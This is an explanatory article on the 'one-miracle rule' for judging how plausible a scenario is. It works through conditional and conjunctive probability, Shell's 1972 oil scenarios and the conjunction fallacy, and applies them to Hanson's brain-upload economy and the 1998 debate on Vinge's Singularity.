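# Counting miracles: how many unlikely assumptions a scenario about advanced AI can contain

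## What it means to count miracles

Counting miracles is a way of judging how plausible a scenario is. A scenario is a description of future events that its writer presents as possible or likely. Its required assumptions are the claims that must be true for its conclusion to follow, and a miracle is a required assumption that is improbable on present evidence. The one-miracle rule is a rule of thumb that a plausible scenario contains at most one miracle.

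Versions of the rule circulate among investors, engineers and corporate planners. The investor Elad Gil, in *Startups & Miracles*, tells founders to work only on companies that need a single miracle, such as one crucial contract or one change in regulation, because each additional miracle multiplies the chance of success by another low probability. A technology manager's blog post, *One Miracle Rule*, applies the same test to projects. The team lists everything the project depends on and may keep only one major unknown. *The miracle count*, by the software engineer Dimitri Glazkov (2021), defines that count as the number of unlikely events a project needs to succeed. Glazkov's example is an affordable flying saucer, which depends on an antigravity drive that nobody has invented.

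Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can be treated the same way, since many of them depend on a series of steps. For example, machines come to match people at most intellectual work, then speed up the design of their successors, and so on to some drastic conclusion. Sceptics object that such arguments require too many unlikely things to happen together. Defenders reply that sceptics miscount by treating connected steps as independent, or by calling a step improbable when measurements already favour it. Both sides rely on the same few ideas from probability theory.

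### Clear scenarios and likely scenarios

People use the one-miracle rule for two purposes and often shift between them. One is to keep a scenario intelligible. A reader can trace every consequence to its cause if the writer changes one thing and holds the rest of the world fixed, but not if ten things change together. The SF Encyclopedia's *Wells's Law* recounts that H. G. Wells held fantastic fiction to one extraordinary assumption per story for much the same reason, and Scientific American's *A Failure of Imagination* connects the habit with the difficulty people generally have in taking in many new things at once.

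The other purpose is to judge whether a scenario is likely to happen, and here the rule can mislead. A story in which an asteroid destroys London next Tuesday contains one change and is easy to follow, but it is almost certainly false. A picture of the world in fifty years that changes a single technology is also easy to follow, but it is improbable because it changes so little. The SF Encyclopedia acknowledges that once a science fiction story leaves the near future, plausibility requires developments on several technological and social fronts. A scenario's clarity is therefore no evidence that it is likely, and its likelihood has to be calculated.

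### The chain rule

A famous use of miracles in forecasting comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes the futures his planning team presented to Shell's top managers in September 1972. One, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, assumed ample oil through 1985 and no great disruption. First, exploration would have to succeed almost everywhere, with 24 million barrels a day coming from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Second, producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even if they could not usefully spend the income and had to leave it in banks, where it lost value to inflation. Third, because this would leave no spare capacity, there could be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

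Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves the scenario required, but only a very small chance that all of them would. That joint chance depends on how success in one province is related to success in another.

The tool for working that out is conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. By definition, P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step for C gives the chain rule:

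P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds whether or not the events influence each other. Suppose three oil provinces each have a 30 percent chance of success. The 30 percent is Shell's figure, and the other figures here are invented for illustration. If the provinces are independent, so that a find in one leaves the odds in the others unchanged, the probability that all three succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If success in the first province would mostly reflect a better drilling technique that would also work elsewhere, the later factors might rise to 0.8 and 0.9, and the probability is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22 percent. If rigs and crews are scarce, so that a big development in one province leaves too few for the others, the later factors might fall to 0.2 and 0.1, and the probability is 0.6 percent.

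Each province can have a 30 percent chance in all three calculations, yet the answers differ by a factor of 36, so every probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier events. A forecaster who multiplies the stand-alone figures assumes the events are independent, which may be far from true. Estimating the third probability correctly is harder, because the forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first two events have already happened and ask what else would be true there. Whatever caused those events may well make the third likelier.

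Philosophers and forecasters call an argument conjunctive when its conclusion holds only if several claims are all true. By the chain rule, the probability that all the claims are true is found by multiplying the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true.

### How many assumptions fit

The number of unlikely assumptions a scenario can contain depends on how probable each one is and on the floor, the probability below which the scenario no longer counts as plausible. If each of n assumptions has conditional probability p, the whole scenario has probability pⁿ. With a floor of 10 percent, for example, a scenario can contain 21 assumptions at 90 percent each, which leaves a total of 10.9 percent, and a 22nd would take it below the floor. It can contain only three assumptions at 50 percent each, or one at 10 percent.

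| Probability of each assumption, given the earlier ones | Number that fit above a 50% floor | Number that fit above a 10% floor | Number that fit above a 1% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68 | 229 | 458 |
| 95% | 13 | 44 | 89 |
| 90% | 6 | 21 | 43 |
| 80% | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 70% | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The one-miracle rule approximates one corner of this table fairly well. With a floor of 10 percent, a scenario that contains an assumption at 10 percent can meet the floor only if everything else in it is certain. A scenario with one assumption at 20 percent can contain six more at 90 percent. Two equally improbable assumptions fit only if each has a probability of at least about 32 percent, and many people would not call an assumption that likely a miracle.

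The rule misleads elsewhere in the table because the count matters less than the probability of each assumption. Thirty assumptions at 90 percent each include no miracle by any ordinary standard, but the probability that all of them hold is about 4 percent. A scenario with one miracle at 20 percent and no other doubtful assumptions is nearly five times as likely.

In *Managing the Entrepreneur's Miracle Budget*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) replaces the count with a budget, the largest total uncertainty a venture can carry and still be viable. The budget grows only logarithmically with the ratio of payoff to cost. To break even, a venture that would pay ten times its cost needs a 10 percent chance of success, and one that would pay a hundred times its cost needs a 1 percent chance. As the table shows, this tenfold increase in payoff only doubles the number of assumptions the venture can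 contain, from one to two if each has a 10 percent chance of holding and from three to six if each has a 50 percent chance.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of floor. A planner can reasonably ignore a 1 percent chance of a mild recession and still prepare for a 1 percent chance of a war. So two people may agree on every probability in a scenario but disagree about whether it deserves attention, because they use different floors.

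### Splitting and merging claims

A worse problem with counting is that the count depends on wording. Suppose a claim has a probability of 10 percent, which most people would count as a miracle. A writer can divide it into five successive steps, each with a conditional probability of about 63 percent, so that no single step is improbable. The number of miracles falls from one to zero, although the scenario is exactly as likely as before. Merging the five steps into one brings the count back to one.

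Real arguments can also be divided into different numbers of claims. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word Singularity for the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a reply that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list (*Singularity*, 1998), Vinge reduced the thesis to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would bring forms of progress harder to understand than those of the past. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen divides Vinge's idea into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years, those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, and the result transforms the world beyond recognition. The extra step comes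 largely from separating the arrival of human-level machines from their self-improvement, since Vinge's first claim covers both in a single phrase.

A reader of Nielsen's essay objected in the comments that one could keep adding steps, each of which would lower the overall probability. Nielsen answered that this can't happen if the probabilities are consistent. If C cannot happen without some intermediate event B′, and B′ cannot happen without B, then P(C given B) equals P(B′ given B) × P(C given B′), so replacing the old factor with the two new ones leaves the overall probability unchanged.

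The reader replied that, in practice, someone who thinks any uncertain step deserves a figure between 20 and 90 percent will give that range to the original claim. If the claim is split in two, the same person will give that range to each half and arrive at 4 to 81 percent, although the evidence has not changed. The reader had a point, and Nielsen's reply supplies a remedy. Suppose a sceptic inserts four further steps between building human-level machines and letting them run freely, and rates each at 50 percent. The product is one sixteenth, so the sceptic is claiming a chance of more than 93 percent that people who had built such machines would keep them contained. Nielsen thought that absurd, because significant technologies rarely stay contained for long, and concluded that the 50 percent figures must be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this way of reaching a falsely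 low total the multiple-stage fallacy.

The remedy for any list of assumptions is to multiply the probabilities of consecutive steps and ask whether the product is a believable probability for the claim they came from.

Even when the wording is fixed, people disagree about which assumptions are miracles. Glazkov recalls teams that failed to notice a miracle among their dependencies. He also recalls technical leads who saw one in every dependency and built enormous self-contained projects to avoid relying on anyone else.

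### Several routes to one outcome

Some conclusions do not need every assumption. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to work, and its arithmetic runs the other way. If there are n independent routes and each has probability p, the chance that a given route fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

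If five independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. With seven routes it is 52 percent, so the outcome is more likely than not even though each route would count as a miracle. If the outcome instead needed five such routes to all succeed, its probability would be one in 100,000.

The formula assumes independence, which is often the weakest part of a disjunctive argument. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that some obstacle blocks all five routes, and that without the obstacle each route independently works half the time. Each route still has a 10 percent chance of working, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 19 percent. If the routes always succeed or fail together, that chance is 10 percent, the same as for a single route. Negative correlation raises the chance.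 If the success of one route rules out the others, the probabilities add up, and five routes at 10 percent each give 50 percent.

Positive correlation between assumptions raises the probability of a conjunctive argument and lowers that of a disjunctive one. In a dispute about a scenario, asking which assumptions share a cause may therefore be more useful than counting them.

### Measured trends

A miracle is improbable *on present evidence*, so new evidence can make it likely. Wack illustrates this with the river Ganges. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin, an extraordinary flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. A resident of Benares who has heard nothing of the rain would think a great flood next week improbable, but anyone who has measured the rainfall upstream would expect it.

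Shell's planners came to see the oil market in this way. Oil imports by the consuming countries had long grown by about one million barrels a day each year, then by about two million, and the planners expected much larger increases in the mid-1970s. American oil production had already peaked, American gas production levelled off in 1972, and Japanese demand for oil was rising by some 20 percent a year. The planners found no producing country with both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the income, so none had a strong reason to meet the extra demand. Most managers at Shell still expected more drilling, more refineries and more tankers, and thought a severe price shock was outlandish. The planners concluded from their figures that the shock was the natural expectation and continued expansion was the outlandish one. By 1973 they had made the disruption their "surprise-free" scenario,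 and the oil embargo came that autumn. Wack wrote this account of his own team's success a dozen years later, so it may be biased, although the growth in imports was a matter of record.

Gans distinguishes real miracles, which are uncertain factors that people can resolve only by trying, from apparent miracles, which look uncertain but can be resolved by investigation. Shell's oil shock was largely an apparent miracle.

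Trend extrapolation, which means forecasting that a measured rate of change will continue, requires assuming that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. Wack reproduces a 1978 forecast of world oil demand by a large and well-respected oil company. By 1984 actual demand was far outside the forecast range. Continuing a trend can itself require miracles. In Resilience's *Thinking in miracles* (2012), Andrew Curry, a British futures consultant, recalls a set of scenarios that Curry's firm drew up for British government at the end of 2010, during cuts to public spending. The scenario that only extended present trends needed three miracles. Private firms would have to replace the lost public jobs quickly and at good salaries, the effects would have to fall fairly evenly across the regions, and they would have to fall evenly across groups such as women and the young. By 2012 Curry judged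 that none of this was happening.

Business as usual is also a scenario, so a critic who counts the miracles in a dramatic forecast should count them in a forecast of business as usual too.

### The conjunction fallacy

A rule for counting assumptions is useful because experiments suggest that people often find an elaborate story more believable than a simple one. No factor in the chain rule can exceed one, so adding an assumption can never make a scenario more probable, and P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people readily break this rule, and they named the error the conjunction fallacy.

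Their best-known test describes a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken, very bright, and a former philosophy student concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it. Statistical training helped somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and who rated the statements on a scale, 36 percent made the error. When the experimenters left out the description and said only that Linda was 31, almost everyone got it right, so the error came from the fit between the description and the word "feminist".

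Tversky and Kahneman then tested scenarios on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations in the same year. Both groups used a nine-point scale running from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, so the more demanding scenario was judged more than three times as likely.

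Answers to two other pairs of questions showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. Forecasters gave a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students in British Columbia gave a probability of 2.2 percent to a North American flood that drowned more than a thousand people, and 3.1 percent to such a flood following an earthquake in California.

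Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. A more charitable reading is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a path to a diplomatic rupture that the first group had overlooked, which would make 0.14 percent the worse estimate. But the two averages cannot both be right, and either way the forecasters had trouble judging an outcome until somebody described how it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation fits the chain rule. People find it natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and this higher figure then serves as an anchor. On this account, the forecasters had P(suspension given invasion) in mind and made too little allowance for the improbability of the invasion.

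Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65 percent gave the higher figure to the combination, which can't be more common than heart attacks alone. The share fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 percent when the question concerned 100 men and asked for numbers instead of percentages. With both changes it was 11 percent. This is decent evidence for listing assumptions and estimating them separately, at least where people can picture the cases.

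The same paper warns that people who judge the future by writing out scenarios tend to favour a plan's success over an equally probable failure. A plan succeeds through a sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story. A careful plan can also fail in many ways, but each is unlikely and none makes a good story on its own.

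## One big change at a time: Hanson's upload scenario

H. G. Wells gave the best-known statement of his rule for fantastic fiction in 1933, in the introduction to a collected edition of his scientific romances. In a passage reprinted in the SF Encyclopedia, he wrote that anyone can invent a world shaped like a dumb-bell, but the invention becomes interesting when the writer puts it in everyday terms and keeps every other marvel out of the story. You would wonder what to do if one pig flew over a hedge at you, he explained, but you would stop caring if the hedges and houses also began to fly, because "Nothing remains interesting, where anything may happen." In 1970 the science fiction writer James Blish, writing as William Atheling Jr, paraphrased the rule more strictly, saying that Wells allowed one fantastic assumption per story and required the writer to develop it as logically as possible.

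Wells was explaining how to win a reader's belief. He advised writers to trick the reader into conceding the assumption, which he called an "impossible hypothesis", and then to keep everything else human and real. Earlier writers had relied on magic, but by the end of the nineteenth century readers would hardly believe in it even for a moment, so Wells used scientific patter instead. The patter makes an invisible man easier to accept in a story but doesn't make one more likely to exist. Writers can break the rule and still hold their readers. The plot of John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951) needs both a species of dangerous plant and a disaster that blinds nearly everyone, giving the plants the advantage over people.

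Sixty years after Wells's introduction, Robin Hanson put a similar restriction on a forecast, which had to be likely as well as clear.

### The upload scenario of 1994

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) starts from the difficulty of foreseeing the effects of several changes at once. People may feel sure that humanity will eventually colonise space or build objects atom by atom. But so much else may change before and during those developments that nobody can say with much confidence how they would affect an ordinary person. Hanson calls this a "fog of possibilities". If each of ten inventions may or may not arrive in time to matter, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the effects of any one invention may depend on which others arrive.

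Hanson wanted a change whose main effects would be much the same in most of those worlds. He chose the upload, a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Researchers would first learn to model small brain units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They would then take apart a real brain, record every unit along with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would respond to the same inputs in the same general way as the original person. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

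The scenario also requires that uploads arrive before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. Hanson argues that owning such an AI could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, and there would be hardly any point in working. If such AI is hard to write, human labour stays valuable, and output still falls by a substantial fraction when people do less of the work. Hanson can therefore allow many other changes, such as computers beating people at many particular tasks or workers using so many artificial aids that they resemble cyborgs, as long as the work still needs a human brain.

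Hanson's evidence that AI is hard was his impression from nine years of AI research, and he noted that many researchers disagreed. He also assumed that uploads would keep ordinary human motives and abilities. People who understand the brain poorly can neither write a mind from scratch nor redesign an existing one, so the two assumptions share a cause, and the first makes the second more likely.

### Wages, population and values

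The economic argument depends on copying. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from nothing. She might well agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages and any savings would cover some minimum standard. If wages are far enough above that minimum, nobody else needs to pay for the copy, because it can borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

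In simplified form, a copy can pay its way as long as

w > m + d

where w is the yearly wage, m is the lowest yearly income the upload will accept, and d is the yearly repayment on its hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000, an upload will live on $20,000, and repayments come to $10,000. Copying then continues until competition has pushed the wage down to about $30,000. Most uploads may refuse to take part. Hanson needs only enough willing ones that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one person. The same happens more slowly in trades that no upload has learned, since a copy can borrow to pay for its training too.

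Human parents need years to raise and train a worker, but a copied upload can start work at once. The upload population could grow as fast as factories built brains and bodies, if somebody would finance them and the economy could absorb the workers. Hanson expected total wealth to rise and wages to fall for both ordinary people and uploads. People who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to diversify their savings. He thought politicians under pressure would do better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban copying.

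Hanson argues that wages would fall to subsistence even if few people capable of being productive uploads would accept such wages at first, because selection would change the population's values. Wealth per person has been rising for only about a dozen human generations, too short a time for evolution to respond. But uploads could reproduce as fast as the economy changed, and each copy would begin with exactly the original's values. Investors would speed up the process by lending to capable people who would accept the lowest wages, since those people would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expected the resulting population to value life even when it was hard and to give up luxuries that didn't make it more productive. Its members might regard the deletion of a short-lived copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

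All of this traces back to one change, the ability to copy a worker, so the essay keeps to Wells's rule, although the scenario requires more than one assumption.

| Required assumption | Hanson's grounds for it | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Computers match the power of the human brain | Technical progress and economic growth continue | Uploads can't run, or run too slowly to compete |
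| Human-level AI is harder to achieve than uploading | His experience of AI research | AI does the work that uploads would have done |
| Models of small brain units can reproduce a whole person's behaviour | Physics and biochemistry are local, and brain states tolerate small disturbances | There are no working uploads |
| Some productive people agree to a scan that may destroy their brains | Investors could make a great deal of money from uploads | The first uploads come later or cost more |
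| Some uploads will copy themselves for low pay | Human values vary, and a few willing people are enough | Wages fall less |
| Governments do not stop copying everywhere | There is no world government, and people could copy in secret | The change comes later |

In 1994, Hanson called the scenario "rather likely" but gave no probabilities. Only the assumption about growth in computing power was supported by a long measured trend. But Vernor Vinge pointed out an advantage of the assumption about brain models in a message included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He wrote that uploading sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments. Someone who doubts that engineers can design a mind may still accept that they could copy one.

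Hanson's assumption that uploads would arrive before other advanced AI has proved to be the weakest. Nobody has yet uploaded a human brain, and AI built without brain scans has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

### The Age of Em

Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems". He places the em era within about the next hundred years, in a few dense cities. It may last only a year or two by the calendar, but ems run so fast that it feels like millennia to them. Most have office jobs, spend half or more of their waking hours at work and can barely afford to exist. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates the economics with a company that fills a thousand programming jobs with copies of one excellent programmer. A hospital could let an em surgeon sleep for one night, save the rested state and start a fresh copy from it every morning.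 Hanson's account is detailed enough to include two pages on how people of the far future might swear.

Interviewed by Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson described his approach as "taking this one big assumption and working out its details". The assumption was already standard in science fiction, and he applied standard social science to it. But he also listed several simplifying assumptions:

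- The em economy has settled down, so the book can leave out most of the transition.
- Regulation is light and competition is strong.
- People can copy ems, erase them and change their speed, but can't alter their minds much.
- Practices that nobody fully understands, such as swearing, continue in some form.

Hanson compared this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, which he said is what theorists usually do. They choose assumptions that let them reach concrete results. That is a good reason to use an assumption in a model, but it doesn't make the assumption any more likely to come true.

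The reviewer at Slate Star Codex thought Hanson's reliance on competition was especially risky, because it leads him to expect future people to converge on the most efficient institutions. The reviewer attributes to the same reasoning a 1900 prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. It was made by the engineer John Watkins, whom Hanson cites as a successful forecaster. The reviewer judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

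In a passage the reviewer quotes, Hanson writes that he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold. If it still informed 5 percent of situations when they failed, the implied chance would be one in five. These calculations are rough because both of Hanson's figures are minimums, but they suggest that he considered the em world a serious possibility, though less likely than not.

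According to Fitch, Hanson puts the odds that the whole picture is accurate much lower, at less than one in a thousand. This is consistent with the higher figures because a long description can be useful without being right throughout. Even if the big assumption were certain, a hundred independent details, each 93 percent likely, would have only about a 0.07 percent chance of all being right.

### What else would have changed

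In *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2001), the Australian writer Damien Broderick considered a wider range of inventions, treating each as if it were the only big change, though he admitted that big changes have never come one at a time. "The Spike" was his name for the Singularity.

The same admission is the main objection to Hanson's scenario. Doctors and AI developers would also want instruments that could record every synapse in a brain, and the computers needed to run the recording would have many other uses. Some of these uses would probably come before uploading. A forecaster who holds the rest of the world fixed can make the same mistake as the older science fiction writers, mentioned in the SF Encyclopedia, who put chain-smoking crews on future spaceships.

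Hanson's scenario also includes a second technology, nanotechnology. To show how uploads might live, he describes a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall that moves some 260 times faster than ours and has a brain that uses about 16 watts. The brain depends on Eric Drexler's designs for nanomechanical computers, although atom-by-atom construction was one of the changes whose effects Hanson had said were hard to predict. His wage argument doesn't need the tiny bodies. They make uploads easier to picture, and they come from an earlier post, *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992), where he complained that the usual descriptions were so alien that they repelled people. Much as Wells did, Hanson surrounds the strange idea with familiar details. In the 1994 essay, the little people live among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day.

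Members of the Extropians, a mailing list about radical technological change, discussed similar questions in a January 1999 thread called *Paths to Uploading*. Eugene Leitl (1999) wrote that uploading, if it ever became feasible, would probably take a few decades, and that forecasts that far ahead were already badly distorted. Billy Brown (1999) thought major life extension should be far easier than uploading, and that if life extension, AI or nanotechnology came first, it would change how the public reacted to uploading. Bryan Moss (1999) argued that society would accept uploads only if AI had arrived before them. If he was right, Hanson's scenario has a problem, because the order most favourable to public acceptance would remove the economic reason for making uploads.

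Hal Finney (1999) doubted that anyone could pick the right change in advance. Since the 1950s, people had kept predicting that fusion power, AI and space colonies were twenty years away. Meanwhile the Internet, which few had anticipated, had transformed the world. Finney expected AI to remain a distant prospect and had more hope of a surprise from biotechnology, perhaps a pill against ageing by 2015. His guess about AI now looks wrong, which tends to support his doubt about such predictions.

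Hanson had answered the general objection in the essay. He conceded that much would change before uploads arrived, but thought the transition was so fundamental that some consequences would be clear anyway. He compared it to the crack of dawn, which has sharp effects whatever happened during the night.

The reply works against any change that leaves employers needing human minds and uploads free to copy themselves. Longer lives or colonies in space, for example, would not stop a lawyer's copies from competing with her. The reply is weaker against political change. Hanson argued that, without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploads until some country developed them. He also argued that computers would improve during the delay, making the transition more sudden. But several decades of other upheavals might produce stronger governments or agreements.

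The reply fails against human-level AI, and the scenario itself creates part of this danger, because research on small brain units has to advance far enough to make uploads possible without teaching anyone how to build a mind from scratch. Porting software shows that people can have the first kind of knowledge without the second, but not that this will remain true for long. Hanson accepted that the upload era would end when AI became competitive or when people learned to redesign brains, and he found it particularly hard to project beyond that point.

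### The history of the phrase

Listing a scenario's assumptions was a well-documented practice on the Extropians list. In the same January 1999 discussion, Brown described an AI that improves itself to vastly superhuman ability within days and then builds advanced manufacturing machines within hours. Anders Sandberg (1999) objected that the scenario relied on "a lot of unsaid assumptions". Brown replied the next day that it was neither inevitable nor the most likely outcome, and listed the conditions it needed. People would have to create a program that could write software as well as a human, but only after hardware much faster than the human mind existed, which he expected between 2010 and 2020, and before the enhancement of human intelligence was well under way. Neither Brown nor Sandberg set a limit on how many assumptions a scenario could contain.

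Participants in the list's debate of September 1998 came close to a one-miracle rule, but none of the fifteen selected posts states one. Mitchell Porter suggested generating scenarios from a matrix of assumptions and uncertainties. Vinge liked the suggestion for a subject as open as the Singularity, but noted that some scenario work gains power from concentrating on three or four scenarios and a few wild cards. That limits the number of scenarios, but each could still contain any number of improbable events. Hanson complained in the same debate that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, but he was objecting to a refusal to analyse the future at all.

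The word "miracle" and the limit of one seem to have separate histories. Shell's planners had a "three-miracles" scenario by 1972, but they did not set the maximum at one. Wells and Blish did, but they wrote of marvels and fantastic assumptions rather than miracles. According to *You don't understand science fiction* (2026), many writers now call the permitted falsehood the "One Big Lie". Investors and engineers have since combined the word with the limit, but the author of the phrase "one-miracle rule" is unknown.

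## The 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity

The Extropians' debate of September 1998 was the last stage of an event Hanson organised to examine Vernor Vinge's version of the Singularity. He chose a single idea because people who discussed the Singularity seldom stayed on one topic long enough to test it, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, including Hanson himself. The 21 who did not included the statistician I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Hanson's announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge answered all 13 in writing, and from 6 September anyone on the mailing list could join two weeks of open discussion.

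### Vinge's thesis

Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might "wake up" as a single mind, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on how steadily hardware was improving.

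Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design through the survival or death of animals. People can imagine the consequences of an action, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would gain a similar advantage over people, and could use it to create even more intelligent machines. Good had made the central argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed everyone at intellectual work could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

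In his replies to the critics, Vinge reduced the thesis to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable". Neither claim specifies how fast things would change after superhuman intelligence arrives.

Hanson considered speed the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that over a billion years our descendants might build superhuman minds and a world we can't picture. Vinge expected the minds within a few decades and the new world within a few years after that. He seemed to argue that this would happen so quickly because progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and Hanson wanted him to defend that argument. Vinge instead restated his two points and said that they left the form of the post-human world open. In one of the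 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing. However, Vinge had warned that his teaching duties might keep his answers slow or brief, as Hanson (1998) reported in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*.

The exchange shows a weakness in counting assumptions. Vinge's short version needs fewer assumptions than his essay because he claims less in it. A reader who accepts both of its points could still expect the changes to take a century.

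Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Hanson was wrong to focus on one man's concept. He argued that the Singularity was something that would happen to a civilisation, and that Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it. In an earlier post that day, Yudkowsky had listed the factual questions the Singularity depended on: how long computing would keep improving, how a self-improving AI would develop, what technology superhuman minds could create, whether people could enhance their brains, what enhanced brains could do, and how society would respond. He gave no probabilities, but he agreed with Hanson that a debate needs assumptions specific enough to challenge.

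### How the critics divided it

Four of the commenters broke Vinge's idea into separate claims. They were the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Hanson.

| Critic | Required assumption | Critic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Technological development becomes extremely fast ("Verticality") | Fairly likely |
| Bostrom | People create superhuman AI ("Superintelligence") | Fairly likely |
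| Bostrom | Beyond some date, people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows from physics ("Unpredictability") | Doubtful |
| Nielsen | Within a few decades, AIs dominate every area of life where human superiority has mattered | Highly questionable |
| Nielsen | If they do, nobody can predict what happens next | Far too pessimistic |
| Nielsen | New technology will make possible anything that physics allows, so prediction is pointless | Far too pessimistic |
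| More | Superintelligence follows human-level AI quickly and almost automatically | Doubtful |
| More | Everything then changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks | Even more doubtful |
| Hanson | Smarter minds produce still smarter minds faster | Doubtful |
| Hanson | Those minds are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish | Doubtful |

The lists overlap but don't match. Bostrom, Nielsen and Hanson all included a claim that people can't foresee or understand the post-human world, while More's two assumptions concern only speed. Vinge didn't need Nielsen's third hypothesis, since he speculated freely about post-human life. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) later found nine meanings of the term in use. He put the main ones into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that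 leads to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom with noticing these three first.

The critics' best arguments were against the claim that the world after the Singularity would be unpredictable. Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim because it rules out any useful knowledge of that world. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events, since they could not tell which actions would help. Nielsen observed that prediction requires only that some outcomes be more probable than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available evidence made it very likely. Physics and computer science also set limits that apply to any mind, such as the apparent impossibility of sending signals faster than light. Hal Finney took up the comparison between humans and insects, noting that a butterfly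 does not understand people, but its instinct to avoid large animals often keeps it out of their nets.

Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He allowed that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with vast unconscious processing beneath it. The critics had found an improbable assumption that the rest of the thesis did not need, since superhuman AI could arrive quickly in a world that people could partly foresee.

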